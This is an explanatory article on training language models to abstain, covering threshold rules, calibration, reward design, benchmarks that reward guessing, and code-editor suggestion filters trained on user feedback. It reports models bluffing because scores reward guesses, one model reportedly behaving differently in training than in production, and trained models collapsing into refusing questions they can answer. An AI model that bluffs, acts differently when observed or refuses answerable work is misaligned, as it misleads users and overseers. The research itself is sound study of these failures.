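# Teaching AI models when to abstain using feedback from deployment

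## Abstention, calibration and feedback from use

A language model abstains when it declines to answer or act, whether by outputting "I don't know", showing no suggestion, or handing the matter to a person. Developers care about abstention because language models produce confident falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, that read as fluently as correct answers. Developers usually teach and check abstention with graded tests, which have a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring rule chosen in advance. Real use provides a different kind of evidence, including users' corrections, rejected edits, code that fails when users run it, and the outcomes of forecasts.

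In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered with a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

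On a graded test, the grader compares the expansion with the reference answer and marks it wrong, which gives the developer a label at once. (If the test counts only right answers, "I don't know" would also have scored zero, so guessing carries no penalty.) In real use, no one checks the expansion against a reference answer. If a student copies it onto a slide, a supervisor may strike it out the following week, in a document that the chatbot's maker never sees, or it may stay there for good. The maker has only the interaction log, a stored record of what users asked, what the model did and how they responded. Here the log shows a question, an answer and no sign that the user was dissatisfied.

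### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes hedged and self-contradictory replies. Abstention is easier to count in the narrow sense, where a model either answers or does not. Hedges then count as uncertainty expression, a broader term for any way a model conveys how sure it is, whether by a stated probability, a hedge, a clarifying question or an abstention.

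A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Calibration does not determine whether the model abstains when its confidence is low. A perfectly calibrated model could answer every question it receives, including those where it accurately reports only a 3% chance of being right.

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports both models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly, so its coverage was 48% and its selective risk was 26/48, or 54%. o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and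 answered 75% incorrectly, so its coverage was 99% and its selective risk was 76%. gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

Selective risk on its own is easy to improve, since a model can simply answer fewer questions. A model that abstains on everything makes no errors, but Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, note that it has zero coverage, zero utility and an undefined selective risk, because there are no answers to divide by. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, say that predicting almost always at low accuracy and predicting rarely at high accuracy are both inadequate in practice.

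### The threshold rule

Where between the extremes should a model stop answering? Let a right answer earn *a*, a wrong answer cost *b*, and abstaining earn 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

This is better than nothing when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*a* + *b*) > *b*, so the model should answer when

*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

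The right-hand side is the abstention threshold: the probability of success below which abstaining is worth more than answering.

If a right answer to a trivia question earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the confidence threshold for answering is 1/2. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99/100. (The ratio is invented, but few people would put it near 1.) If the model is 80% confident in both cases, answering the trivia question is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, and giving the dose is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 99 = −19. Kalai and colleagues draw a similar contrast between made-up acronyms and made-up capacity limits for elevators.

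The derivation assumes that abstaining carries no penalty, but it often does. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who declines to diagnose and orders more laboratory tests, which take time and money. If abstaining carries a penalty of *d*, the threshold falls to (*b* − *d*)/(*a* + *b*). With *d* = 9 in the dose example, the threshold drops from 99% to 90%. A model used at a bedside where no pharmacist is available should therefore answer somewhat more readily than the same model in a well-staffed hospital.

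Chow described an optimum rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), an early work in what researchers now call classification with a reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from rejecting. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of ε, that means answering when *p* exceeds 1 − ε, which is *b*/(*a* + *b*) in other units. The paper also addresses the problem that people may be unable to measure the two losses on the same scale. They can instead fix a tolerable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both formulations also yield a threshold on expected loss.

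*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold *p* lies. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the estimated probabilities were significantly wrong.

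### Calibrated, but abstaining at the wrong point

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 1,000 questions. It is 95% confident on 200 of them, 70% confident on 300, and 40% confident on the remaining 500. The table shows the scores for four policies this model could follow, first at the trivia stakes and then at the dose stakes.

| Policy | Coverage | Right / wrong | Selective risk | Trivia score (*b* = 1) | Dose score (*b* = 99) |
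|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 600 / 400 | 40% | +200 | −39,000 |
| Answer above 50% | 50% | 400 / 100 | 20% | +300 | −9,500 |
| Answer above 90% | 20% | 190 / 10 | 5% | +180 | −800 |
| Never answer | 0% | 0 / 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Calibration is identical in every row. With the trivia stakes, a 50% cutoff is best, and a model that never answers gives up 300 points. With the dose stakes, never answering scores best because no group of questions reaches 99%. That policy is sensible for this model, but it also means the model is unsuitable for recommending doses.

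*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a real case of the same mismatch. The researchers calibrated Gemma 27B's confidence on 1,000 separate trials, then observed when it abstained with no threshold in its instructions. Gemma tended to answer unless its confidence was below 38.6%. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the answers it gave with confidence between 38.6% and 50% would lose points on average.

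*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models still answered nearly everything. The researchers then replaced the models' own decisions with the threshold rule, applied to their stated confidence. On HLE, a very hard set of exam questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above; GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 on a normalised scale. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on those questions ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and a correct threshold cannot help much when confidence is that inaccurate.

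A rise in abstention can also mislead. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' trial did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

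### Reward, reinforcement learning and RLHF

If instructions move the threshold so unreliably, the obvious alternative is training, which needs a reward, a number that measures how good an output was. Choosing the rewards also sets the threshold, even if the developer did not have one in mind. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TruthRL, which assigns +1 to a correct answer, 0 to an abstention and −1 to an error. With *a* = *b* = 1, the rule gives a threshold of 50%. Terven and colleagues used 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for an error, where τ is the threshold the developer wants. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85.

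Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-reward outputs more likely. In most of Terven and colleagues' runs, the model produced eight responses to each question, and the training procedure compared each response's reward with the mean of the other seven. Responses above that mean became more likely, and those below it less likely. Suppose that at τ = 0.75 two of the eight are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know", with rewards of 0.25, −0.75 and 0 respectively. A right answer is then 0.75 above the mean of the other seven, the abstention is 0.46 above and a wrong answer is 0.39 below. The update therefore pushes the model towards "I don't know" on this question, though less strongly than towards the right answer.

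In practice, a trained model's threshold for abstaining can differ from the one its reward implies. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage barely moved when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, and that its advantage over a good external confidence filter came mainly from better answers and hardly at all from better choices about when to abstain. Terven and colleagues saw no consistent gain from their changes to the reinforcement-learning recipe. They did better by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate selector on 8,000 graded answers to decide which ones to release. Compared with a filter on the original model's calibrated confidence, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, it still scored below always abstaining, so what it had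 learned about where to set the cutoff did not transfer well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the answer key with people's preferences. Raters compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues describe researchers who used RLHF to teach abstention by collecting preferences about factuality. In RLHF, *a* and *b* are implicit in how much more the raters dislike a wrong answer than an "I don't know", and a rater who misses an error rewards it as a right answer. The resulting bias can favour either answering or abstaining. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that RLHF induces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users.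 Wen and colleagues warn that preference data which favours abstention can make a model abstain too much.

### The consequences of an answer in use

RLHF raters usually judge a response from its text. A deployment consequence is an effect of a model's output in real use that somebody can record as feedback. The main kinds differ considerably in how soon they appear and what they fail to capture. The delays below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary between products.

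| Consequence | Typical delay | Who observes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Seconds | The user, through a button | Nearly all exchanges; errors the user does not notice |
| Correction | The next message, or days later outside the conversation | The user | Errors the user cannot recognise; users who give up and leave |
| Rejected edit | Seconds to minutes | The editing software | The reason for rejecting; accepted edits that fail later |
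| Failed task | Minutes to weeks | Automated checks, the user, or whoever inherits the work | Which step caused the failure; flaws that no check covers |
| Retraction | Months to years | Authors, editors and outside readers | Errors in work that nobody re-examines |
| Resolved event | Until the date fixed by the question | Anyone with access to the public record | Questions with no clear outcome; what an error cost |

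The fastest signals are scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers used the thumbs buttons on 0.6% of about 36,000 turns, and the tone of their next message carried a signal about 8% of the time. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with a Chinese assistant, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrasings.

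Users often repeat requests, but the repeats are hard to interpret because people ask again for many reasons. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which builds tests from coding conversations, counts both direct corrections and some requests for repetition as negative feedback, though only a correction shows what the answer should have been. User satisfaction is also weak evidence that an answer was right. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. The student with the PGGB slide is in the same position. When a model abstains, usually nobody finds out whether its answer would have been right.

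To set an abstention threshold, a model needs some idea of how likely its answers are to be right and how much it matters whether they are right or wrong. When a forecast resolves, the model can learn whether its answer was right, but not how much that mattered. A failed task may show how much an error mattered, but not which of forty earlier outputs caused it. A thumbs-down combines the answer's correctness, its consequences and the user's mood in one signal. Which of these kinds of feedback, if any, can teach a model where to set its threshold?

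## What graded tests teach about abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue that most graded tests currently teach models to guess, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". In OpenAI's example, someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, and the model has no information about it. Answering "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining is certain to earn nothing. Under this grading, *b* in the threshold rule is 0, so the threshold is also 0 and the model should answer however unsure it is.

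Whatever a model believes about the right answer, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining never has the highest expected score. In an example from OpenAI's September 2025 preprint, two models have the same knowledge. Model A signals when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses wherever A would abstain. B gets the higher score, so a developer who selects models by score will select B.

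Some of the errors come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a body of text. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Researchers have many methods for reducing these errors after pretraining, but a method that turns wrong guesses into abstentions usually turns some lucky guesses into abstentions too. This lowers accuracy, so the method appears to make the model worse.

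Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". For example, a broken patch and an admission of uncertainty both score zero on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses language models to score replies to real users' requests out of ten. A reply that does not meaningfully help gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so a bluff may still score higher than an abstention.

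### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which give the model the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold the tester wants. With these values, the threshold rule gives a threshold of *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The tester can create the same incentives by giving 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for an error, and Kalai and colleagues consider this version easier to understand.

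Human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Testers of language models have usually applied such penalties only when scoring, so the model cannot take them into account. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets the model do so, and it lets testers use the same question at several confidence thresholds, including zero, where the right policy is to guess.

Kalai and colleagues then checked whether open rubrics would reward a developer for reducing hallucinations. They gave four frontier models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. For the mitigation, each model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table shows average scores with and without the mitigation.

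| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy when told to guess | Score at a stated 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The mitigation lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy and raised it under an open rubric. The middle column is weaker evidence than it seems. Abstaining is pointless when there is no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers there instead. The experiment also measures only what the scores would favour, not whether developers would act on them.

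In Kalai and colleagues' own run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini again had lower accuracy than o4-mini, at 16.0% against 20.6%. When the prompt said that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini with the same prompt. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained, although it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

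### Whether models act on their confidence

A scoring rule can teach a threshold only if the model has some internal estimate of its chances of being right and acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether models do this. The researchers first asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and it got 63.7% right. When they added the option, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other predictors they tried.

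To test whether confidence affects abstention rather than only predicting it, the researchers intervened in a second model, Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly, and took the average difference between the two sets. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while it worked through 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions with no intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

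That is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option, so the direction they extracted could also include a general readiness to abstain. They attributed about 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

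GPT-4o's cutoffs were poor. Without a stated threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. When given a threshold, it followed it loosely and erred towards caution. On questions where it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. The model's confidence is therefore a usable signal for training to start from, but training has to improve both that signal and the cutoff.

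### Training the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained only the signal. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), requires the model to give an answer and a stated confidence *q* every time. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model gets its highest average score by reporting its true chance of being right. A right answer at 80% confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one scores −0.64.

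Without the first term, which rewards correctness, the model could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the model reports its true chance *p* of being correct, the squared term subtracts *p*(1 − *p*) on average. With the reward for correctness, the average is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the best policy is to give the most likely answer and report *p* as its confidence.

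The RLCR reward is closely related to the open rubric. Multiplying the open-rubric scores by 1 − *t* means that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. If a tester releases the model's answer whenever *q* is at least *t*, and averages this score over every threshold *t* from 0 to 1, the result is *qy* − *q*²/2. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore amounts to training on all thresholds at once, and whoever deploys the model can choose one later.

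Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Ordinary training on correctness gave 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 0.03. A second model trained only to judge the first one's answers reduced the gap to 0.07. This achieved most of the benefit without retraining the answering model, but running two large models takes more compute.

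On six datasets the model had not trained on, RLCR's gap was 0.21. That is much smaller than the 0.46 from ordinary training and the untrained model's 0.40, but still large for setting a threshold. With confidence inflated by 21 points, a 90% cutoff would release answers that are right about 69% of the time.

### Training the decision to abstain

The alternative is to let the model choose during training whether to answer or abstain, and to reward the choice. He and colleagues put a target in each prompt and trained a single model to follow it. An earlier group had tried this with randomly chosen targets, but their model behaved almost identically whichever target it was given.

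He and colleagues traced the failure to a step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that six of eight responses are wrong and two abstain. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the abstentions come out at +1.73 and the errors at −0.58. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so the results are the same. The size of the penalty therefore affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and those were rare.

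Removing the division restored the signal, but the very large penalties at high targets then made training unstable. He and colleagues scaled down all the rewards at high targets as training went on. This doesn't change the threshold, because the rewards for right answers, errors and abstentions are all multiplied by the same positive number. They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target therefore made a single model more or less cautious, though its accuracy fell about 9 points short of the 90% target.

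Rewarding a model's decision to answer or abstain can also teach it to refuse nearly everything, including questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points. They also tested it on 500 separate questions that it could answer correctly 94–97% of the time. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering those questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less.

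The hard questions caused this. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from those questions and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000. Penalties on hard questions lower the model's general tendency to answer, including on easy questions. If *s* is the probability of answering, the corrective signal is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), so it fades as the model stops answering. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, known as a KL anchor, but Che and colleagues proved that its effect fades by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

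Che and colleagues built their mixture to meet the conditions for collapse and required the model to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. The model trained by He and colleagues did not collapse, plausibly because their targets were spread evenly from 0 to 90%, so answering still earned more expected reward than refusing on many of the prompts. Che and colleagues recommend the RLCR approach, which trains the model to report its confidence on every question and applies the threshold only at deployment, but with more weight on correctness. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

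*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded abstention for a different purpose, to teach a model to recognise questions that can't be answered from the information given. One example defines *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. On such questions, the model scored 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly saying what was missing. On answerable questions, it scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

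When a question has an answer, these rewards penalise abstaining more than answering wrongly. Suppose a model's guess would almost certainly be wrong, and it estimates a probability *u* that the question is unanswerable. Abstaining with a perfect explanation earns *u* − (1 − *u*) on average, which beats guessing only when *u* is above 50%. Without a correct explanation, *u* has to exceed 77%. The model therefore learns to identify unanswerable questions, but when it identifies a question as answerable, guessing earns more than abstaining even at 1% confidence.

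The training worked on that narrower task. The 3-billion-parameter model's refusals on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. It wrongly refused 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%. With no training, putting five worked examples in the prompt raised refusals on unanswerable questions to 59.2%. When Liang and colleagues removed the training penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, correct refusals rose to 82.4%, but wrong refusals rose to 36.2%.

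### The advantages of an answer key

All of these experiments relied on an answer key, which deployment rarely provides and which gives feedback on the questions a model skips as well as those it answers. Che and colleagues could show that their model that abstained could still produce correct answers because they could force it to respond, 256 times per question, and mark the results. In a live product, the same model would have filled the interaction log with "I don't know", and nobody could have told from the log whether it was right to abstain.

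The key also gives that feedback immediately, making it practical to sample eight responses to a question, score them all and update the model. Testers can control how much evidence the model has, as Damani and colleagues did by removing paragraphs. They can also repeat a question at many thresholds, as He and colleagues did with two sets of competition mathematics problems, using targets one percentage point apart and averaging over 1,024 samples at each. A model can learn when to abstain only by making mistakes, so it helps considerably that no user had to act on the enormous number of wrong answers these runs produced.

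### Stakes and questions from outside the test

An answer key doesn't show how much harm a wrong answer would do. Setting *t* = 0.75 assumes that an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and nothing in a trivia question supports that ratio over any other. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. They suggest that tests without a stated rubric could measure whether a model judges the severity of an error for itself, but someone would still have to quantify the harms. The model from He and colleagues has the same gap, because it can follow a 90% target but a parent asking about a child's medicine will not supply one.

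Graded tests are also limited by the questions they use. A 4-billion-parameter model trained by He and colleagues met every accuracy target on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks for obscure facts, it could answer fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was on average 38 percentage points below the target. It would have scored higher by abstaining on everything. The 30-billion-parameter version fell short by 37 points. Both had trained on mathematics and on questions with paragraphs attached, so they had little practice at recognising when they had never learned a fact, which is when abstaining matters most.

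Some replies in real conversations are also hard to classify as right, wrong or abstaining, such as "I would guess" followed by a date. Testers often use another language model to grade free-form answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. A model trained against such a grader would learn that long bluffs are sometimes rewarded.

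Even a test with realistic questions may not show how a model will act in use. Federico Cassano, who leads research on the in-house model of the code editor Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production.

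## Learning when to show no suggestion in code editors

A code editor's model can avoid the gap between training and production by training on production use. As a developer types, the model predicts the next change to the code, and the editor shows it as a suggestion. The developer accepts it by pressing Tab or rejects it by pressing Escape or continuing to type, usually within seconds. The editor can also abstain by showing nothing. Code completion is therefore the clearest deployed case of a model learning from its users' actions when to abstain.

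In code editors, a model's uncertainty is mostly about what the developer intends, which makes abstaining different from declining a trivia question. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain point out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) that the code so far may not contain enough information to tell what the developer will do next. In that case, even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning should suggest nothing, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts the developer's work.

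### Separate filters

Early systems used a second, much smaller model to decide whether to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, scored each situation with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a number between 0 and 1. It used 11 features, including the programming language, the last characters before the cursor, and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, GitHub implicitly treated the harm of an unwanted suggestion as 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of the benefit of an accepted one.

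Mozannar and colleagues later trained a cascade of models to predict acceptance, using records of 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. Their filter could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, or 42,000. Programmers had rejected 95% of those and accepted about 2,100. The researchers evaluated the filter retrospectively, working out which suggestions it would have hidden after programmers had already seen them all. They therefore knew whether each hidden suggestion had been accepted, which they would not have known with a live filter, but they had to assume that hiding some suggestions would not change the programmers' behaviour.

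Live tests at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, cast doubt on that assumption. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested a model that blocked about 20% of requests before the system generated a suggestion. Suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, and they attribute the difference to developers changing how they worked, which created more occasions for a suggestion. They also tested a filter on finished suggestions in three programming languages, which raised the accept rate (the share of shown suggestions that developers accept) by 33–48%. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10–14%, but these falls were not statistically significant, and each group had only 62 to 151 developers.

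A higher accept rate can also have causes other than the filter. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that used only the developer's behaviour, such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances. The accept rate rose from 18.4% in the months before the filter to 34.2% afterwards, while the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests. Even if developers would have rejected all 768 suggestions, blocking them would have raised the rate only to about 28%. Total acceptances also rose, from 427 to 486, on fewer requests. The developers must have become more willing to accept suggestions, or switched to work that suited the tool better. Only nine people used it regularly, and the study did not assign the filter at random.

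### Cursor Tab's reward

Cursor wanted the model that writes suggestions to also decide when to show them. Its Tab model runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues explain the training with a simple reward: 0.75 if the developer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the developer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. The threshold rule then gives a cutoff of 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. The average reward for showing a suggestion with a chance *p* of acceptance is *p* − 0.25, which is 0.15 when the chance is 40% and −0.15 when it is 10%. These rewards have the same form as Terven and colleagues', with τ = 0.25, but they depend on the developer's response instead of an answer key.

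The model never has to state a probability. Jackson and colleagues rely on training to give it an internal signal for whether a suggestion's chance of being accepted is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions, so 25% is an illustration and may not be the threshold in the product.

### The policy gradient and fresh data

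Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in this case the Tab model itself. The model behaves somewhat randomly, so that the training system can see which actions earn high or low rewards and adjust their probabilities. In symbols,

∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*)].

Here *x* is the state of the code, *y* is the model's action, *R* is the reward, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model with parameters θ takes that action. *J* is the average reward. The gradient ∇log π(*y* | *x*) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The formula multiplies this direction by the reward and averages the result over the actions the model takes. A negative reward reverses the direction, making the action less likely.

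Suppose the model has a single candidate suggestion and shows it with probability *s*. Training then pushes the model towards showing it in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*)(*p* − 0.25), so the model shows it more often when *p* is above 25% and less often when *p* is below. When the model shows nothing, the reward is 0 and adds nothing to this sum. The model therefore learns to stay quiet from the suggestions that developers reject, without any information about whether they would have accepted the ones it withheld. Che and colleagues identified the same factor, *s*(1 − *s*), in their collapsing models. It is close to 0 when *s* is, so a model that had become almost silent would be slow to recover.

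The formula averages over the current model's own actions, so training needs on-policy data, which is data from the same version of the model that is being updated. After an update, the existing logs contain many suggestions the new version rarely makes and may contain none of its new mistakes. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day if the cycle runs without a break. If requests arrive at an even rate, each cycle covers 25 to 33 million of them.

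Live feedback has a disadvantage compared with an answer key or an automatic grader, because a developer judges only one suggestion at a time. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a similar policy gradient, but the model produces eight responses to the same code. A grader that combines a language model with fixed checks scores all eight, so the training can compare them, as it did in Terven and colleagues' work. Cursor lacks such comparisons and has to compensate with a large volume of feedback.

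### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, total acceptances rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the benefit was that developers had fewer suggestions to turn down. Suppose the old accept rate was 30%, roughly the rate at JetBrains. Out of 1,000 suggestions, developers would have accepted 300 and turned down 700. The new model would show 790, of which they would accept 303 and turn down 487.

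These figures don't show how much of the higher accept rate came from better suggestions and how much from withholding unwanted ones. A filter that hid 21% of the old model's suggestions, and only unwanted ones, would have raised the accept rate by 27% without improving the suggestions themselves. Real filters also hide some wanted suggestions, so Cursor's suggestions probably improved too, but Jackson and colleagues report no test that shows by how much.

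Other companies have published similar pairs of figures. In one post, GitHub gives results for three 2025 releases of its next-edit suggestions, which propose changes near the cursor as well as at it. *Introducing Mercury Edit 2*, by Hasanaliyev and Shuttleworth, describes a 2026 model from Inception Labs that was "27% more selective" and whose suggestions developers accepted 48% more often. The table treats every figure as a relative change and takes "more selective" to mean that the model showed fewer suggestions.

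| Model | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Implied total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Mercury Edit 2, 2026 | −27% | +48% | +8% |

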